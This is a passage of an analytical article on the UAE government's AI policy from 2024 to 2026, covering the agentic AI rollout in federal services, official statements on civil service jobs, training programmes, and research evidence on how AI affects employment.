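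Three days later, Khaleej Times published reactions from human-resources specialists. None of those quoted opposed early retirement. Shamma Hazza, based in Abu Dhabi, called it a good idea that would encourage younger people to embrace advanced technology. It would do so only if retirements left vacancies, but under the December terms AI would do the retirees' work. Hanadi Al Jaber said AI already screened job applicants and sometimes rejected them, but she expected the time saved to let her colleagues develop their skills.

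Mira Nasser, who runs training at an Abu Dhabi holding company, said people would lose their jobs to others who used AI, "not to AI". She thought AI could easily replace administrative staff. Nasser, who was 40, would not mind retiring early to work in her family's businesses. The law already allowed her to retire from the age of 45 after 25 years of service. An Emirati "a year or two" from retirement may therefore be in her early forties, with decades of possible working life ahead. She could use early retirement to start a second career, but she could also spend a long time on a pension. The specialists did not discuss what early retirement would cost.

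The council's own recommendations covered data protection, the sharing of government data, support for start-ups, research partnerships and ways to measure the quality of AI-based public services, according to Aletihad's *FNC adopts recommendations on AI* (2024). None of those the article lists concerned job losses, retraining or retirement. The council sent the recommendations back to its technology committee for revision before they could go to the government.

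## 2025 and 2026: broad knowledge and AI agents in government

In 2025 Al Olama spoke less about which jobs AI would take and more about getting departments and companies to use it. At an AI retreat in Dubai that April, he said the government would evaluate every department on how effectively it used AI, according to Circuit's *UAE pushes artificial intelligence use in all government agencies* (2025). At Expand North Star, a start-up event in Dubai, he said he wanted every industry to become "AI-first and AI-native". His example of a good use of AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*, was the smart gates at Dubai's airport, which residents and citizens walk through without showing a passport or dealing with staff.

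He presented the gates as a convenience for travellers, but they also automate the work of the officers who used to check their passports. At the same event he said every federal and local government body now had a chief AI officer. He had long predicted that AI would create new jobs, and these are an example, though each body needs only one.

### Advice to know more things

He returned to the question of which workers AI will replace in a podcast with Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha. According to *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth*, a January 2026 article on the episode in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Al Olama said AI and the internet had made people lose their "breadth of intelligence". He called people now aged 40 to 60 the best generation. He argued that daily life had forced them to understand their surroundings,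 nature and technology, and that this was why even people with less education had built billion-dollar companies.

Al Olama thought only broad knowledge gave people a chance against AI. "If you have to be hyper-specialized, AI can do that better than us," he said. When Kamath suggested that the easiest jobs would be the last to go, Al Olama replied that nobody could say so with conviction. He was just as careful about his own advice: "We are speculating that your chances are higher if you know more things."

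That is very different from his promise in 2024 that people who adopted AI tools would not lose their jobs. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2020 advice to young Emiratis to learn programming, which is a specialised skill. ChatGPT came out after he gave that advice, which is a good enough reason to change it, but someone who chose a degree because of it cannot easily switch.

The new advice also has a weakness, because breadth of knowledge is where people have the least hope of beating a large language model, which can answer questions on nearly every subject. Some specialists are safer than he suggests, because they know things that nobody has written down. A technician who has looked after one type of turbine for 20 years is hyper-specialised, but AI has little text to learn the job from.

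A better argument for breadth concerns tasks more than knowledge. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn found that jobs mixing several kinds of task are harder to automate. A person who can do several things can also change occupation more easily, which matters a great deal to a foreign worker whose residence depends on finding another employer. But employers mostly advertise specific posts that require specific qualifications, so a 20-year-old would still have to specialise in something to get a first job.

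### Half of the federal government in two years

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. He said AI could now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government expected faster services, higher productivity and lower operating costs. It will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they make the change, so they have a strong personal reason to report success.

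It is less clear what would count as half. The target covers services and operations, not staff or working hours, and the Cabinet left each ministry's team to set targets and choose indicators. According to Al Hammadi, in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, the government also plans a self-assessment to determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. A ministry could therefore reach 50 per cent by converting many small procedures, with little effect on its employees, or by converting a few large ones, which would change most people's work.

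The government launched its first four AI agents on 20 May at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. The table follows the descriptions in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026).

| Agent | What it does | Staff it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Speeds up sourcing | Procurement teams |
| Tax auditing | Verifies data and reviews tax | Not specified |
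| Customer happiness | Finds information for replies to the public | Customer service staff |
| Technical support | Manages IT services and helps solve faults | Technical teams |

These descriptions are mostly of augmentation, and are much more modest than the prime minister's talk of systems acting alone. Customer service jobs still look vulnerable, because faster answers do not lead people to ask more questions. Tax auditing jobs may be safer. Tax authorities usually check only a fraction of returns, so cheaper audits could lead to more audits, much as cheaper bank branches once led to more branches.

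The public may soon need less help from staff. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told The National (2026) in May that in a decade or less each citizen could have an AI "concierge" to deal with every department. Six months later the UAE Cabinet approved one, called Mira, for release in March 2027.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI on 25 November. The strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent and to improve the quality and accuracy of results by 90 per cent, according to Gokulan (2026) in *UAE's next AI leap*. The first target could affect employees very differently depending on whether agents reduce waiting time or working time. If an application takes ten days because it waits in a queue, an agent can halve the delay without saving an official much work. If it takes two hours of an official's time and the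 agent cuts that to one, the office needs half as many people for that task.

### Who said what about civil servants

In their main public statements on the project between April and November 2026, officials neither announced civil service job cuts nor promised to keep existing posts. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, who leads the project, came closest to such a promise. "Agentic AI does not replace people, it makes them more capable," he told a workshop in Dubai on 19 June, according to Aletihad's *New government work model strategic directive to realise leadership’s vision* (2026). His claim is about the technology and does not rule out leaving vacancies unfilled.

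At the same workshop, Al Gergawi's ministry presented a plan to convert 75 per cent of its operations. Officials said this would free employees for "higher-value work". The Presidential Court has the same target for its services. Ohood Al Roumi, who chairs the federal personnel authority, expected employees and agents to work "as one team". In August, Huda Al Hashimi, an assistant minister, used the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The prime minister had said in April that "people come first" and that the government would train all its federal employees.

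The aim of lowering operating costs, however, could lead to job cuts. Savings could come from contractors, buildings or software, but salaries are an obvious target, and no official has publicly ruled out savings there. Private employers have been more direct. The National reported that Amazon was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs and Standard Chartered 7,000, and that both gave AI as one of the reasons.

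Al Olama gave none of these assurances. His keynote at the May retreat was about competition between governments. He said that agentic AI improved the speed and quality of decisions, that early adopters would lead the international rankings, and that governments falling behind risked a widening "capability gap". Jobs do not appear in the official account of the speech. In 2017 he had made a similar argument about leadership but linked it to work, saying the leading country would control the global job market.

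His later appearances were much the same. At the June workshop he sat on a panel about moving from experiments to full adoption, but Aletihad did not quote him. He chairs the project's technology and data track, one of five, and told its workshop that the UAE was working towards a more proactive government. Aletihad reported that on 23 September he again described the country's progress in terms of readiness and more efficient services. His role in the project, as in the cabinet, is to supply the technology and the direction, while Al Roumi's authority deals with staff. That may explain why he says so little about staff, although he had proposed the three Rs.

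### Training, and the proposals of 2023 and 2024

Within a month of the April announcement, the Cabinet approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI. It has separate courses for leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and trainers, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. An online platform will adjust the lessons to each employee's role and current ability. The programme teaches people to do their present jobs with new tools, which makes sense if the aim is to use agents quickly but is close to the opposite of what Al Olama recommended to Kamath.

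On 27 November the government named nine companies to help with the training, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. They know the systems well, but they also sell AI to governments, so they have little reason to teach officials when not to use it. Ata (2026) wrote in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that the partnerships were for Emirati federal employees. The 2019 figures imply that about half of federal staff were foreigners, and it is unclear whether foreign staff will get the same training.

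The individual emirates also have their own programmes. In Abu Dhabi, more than 95 per cent of over 30,000 government employees had completed AI training by August 2026, according to Bayoumi (2026), in *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Dubai's AI+ programme is for 50,000 employees (Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches ‘AI+’ to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce*). The Abu Dhabi figure is more useful because it counts people who finished. The November strategy still gave only a target for the 80,000 federal employees. In autumn 2025, state schools began teaching AI as a subject from kindergarten to the final year. This fulfilled a promise Al Olama had made at his first media session and extended it to much younger children.

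All this training for officials amounts to retooling, the second of the three Rs. In its announcements of the agentic AI project, the Cabinet did not mention the other two, training for a different occupation and early retirement for people whose work the agents take over. It also did not mention the fund that Al Olama announced to the Federal National Council in December 2024. The government may have acted on these proposals separately or under other names, since the personnel authority could arrange early retirement without a Cabinet announcement. Still, the project seems to be exactly the situation for which he had suggested them. For example, a procurement clerk who is a year from a pension would fit the terms he gave the council if an agent could do most of the clerk's work.

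Private-sector workers have a different protection, unemployment insurance, which Al Olama did not propose. According to People Matters (2026), the labour minister, Abdulrahman Al Awar, said in February 2026 that over 90 per cent of them were insured. The compulsory scheme started in 2023, covers foreigners as well as citizens, and pays 60 per cent of basic salary for up to three months. For a foreign worker displaced by AI, this is worth more than the offer of early retirement because it provides some income during the search for a new employer. It does not pay for retraining, and three months is very little time to learn another occupation.

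### Research on who loses work

Al Olama has claimed that people who adopt AI keep their jobs and that AI adds jobs overall. Researchers can now test both claims, mostly with evidence from outside the Gulf.

The most worrying results concern young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers. They grouped occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work generative AI could do, and followed employment by age up to July 2025. After allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

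Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its 2022 peak. Many students who took Al Olama's advice in December 2020 and began a computing degree the following year would have graduated around then. These are American figures, and the fall in hiring had other possible causes, such as higher interest rates and technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computing occupations.

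The age gap gives some support to what he told Kamath about older people, but the researchers offered a different explanation. They suggested that AI more easily replaces what people learn from books and courses than what they learn from years of practice. If so, experience protects people more than breadth does, and young people cannot get it without getting a job. They also found that the losses were in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, not in those where they used it to augment their work. This fits the distinction between reskilling and retooling in his 2023 scheme rather well.

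Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is a more direct test of Al Olama's claim about adopters. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, office clerks and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to 2024. They found no detectable effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, far less than the 50 per cent productivity gain he had mentioned in 2023. About 8 per cent of workers had new tasks because of AI, such as checking students' homework for AI use.

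So by 2024, in Denmark at least, refusing to use a chatbot had not "completely finished" anyone. The study is also reassuring about jobs, and Schickling's American figures for August 2026 are consistent with it. The American payroll study can also be right, because total employment in an occupation can grow while employers hire fewer beginners. But the Danish data were collected before companies widely used agents. Daley expected AI agents to be able to do any task a person does with a keyboard and mouse "within a year or two" of May 2026, and the effect of chatbots is little evidence of what would happen then.

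Like the forecasts of the 2010s, the international estimates measure how many jobs AI could affect and do not count lost jobs. In May 2025 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, published an index that scored nearly 30,000 tasks with the help of workers, experts and AI models. The agency estimated that one worker in four worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent were in the most exposed group, which consists mainly of clerical jobs. It expected AI to change most of the exposed jobs without eliminating them. The International Monetary Fund's estimate is higher, at 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in rich countries, because it covers AI more broadly. The fund thought about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries would benefit.

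A later IMF study, from January 2026, used online job advertisements and found that in regions where employers most wanted AI skills, employment in the occupations most vulnerable to AI was 3.6 per cent lower after five years than in regions with less demand for those skills. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the fund, was more optimistic about output, telling the World Governments Summit in Dubai that AI could raise global productivity by up to 0.8 percentage points a year (Georgieva, 2026, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness*). Growth of that size could pay for many new jobs, but it could also come from employers producing more with their existing staff.

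There is much less evidence for the Gulf. A survey of 2,480 employees in 34 Dubai government bodies estimated that about 33 per cent of jobs were highly exposed to generative AI, and that it could do 24 per cent of clerical workers' tasks (Abdulla, 2025, *33% of Dubai government jobs at risk from AI*). If those tasks take up 24 per cent of clerks' working time, AI would free time equal to about 24 full-time posts in an office of 100 clerks. The survey cannot show whether managers would use that time for other work or employ fewer clerks.

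Whether workers use AI is also a poor way to tell who is safe and who is threatened in the UAE, because so many people there already use it. Georgieva cited a Microsoft study that found 64 per cent of the working-age population using AI, the highest share in the world. When most applicants for a job can use the same tools, that skill is no longer much of an advantage.

The UAE's low unemployment rate supports Al Olama's optimism less than a low rate would in most countries, because foreigners who lose their jobs and leave are no longer counted. The number of foreign clerks or programmers could therefore fall without unemployment rising. Work permit records would be a better measure, because MOHRE, which issues the permits, could use them to count by occupation how many workers lost a job and how many of them found another in the UAE.
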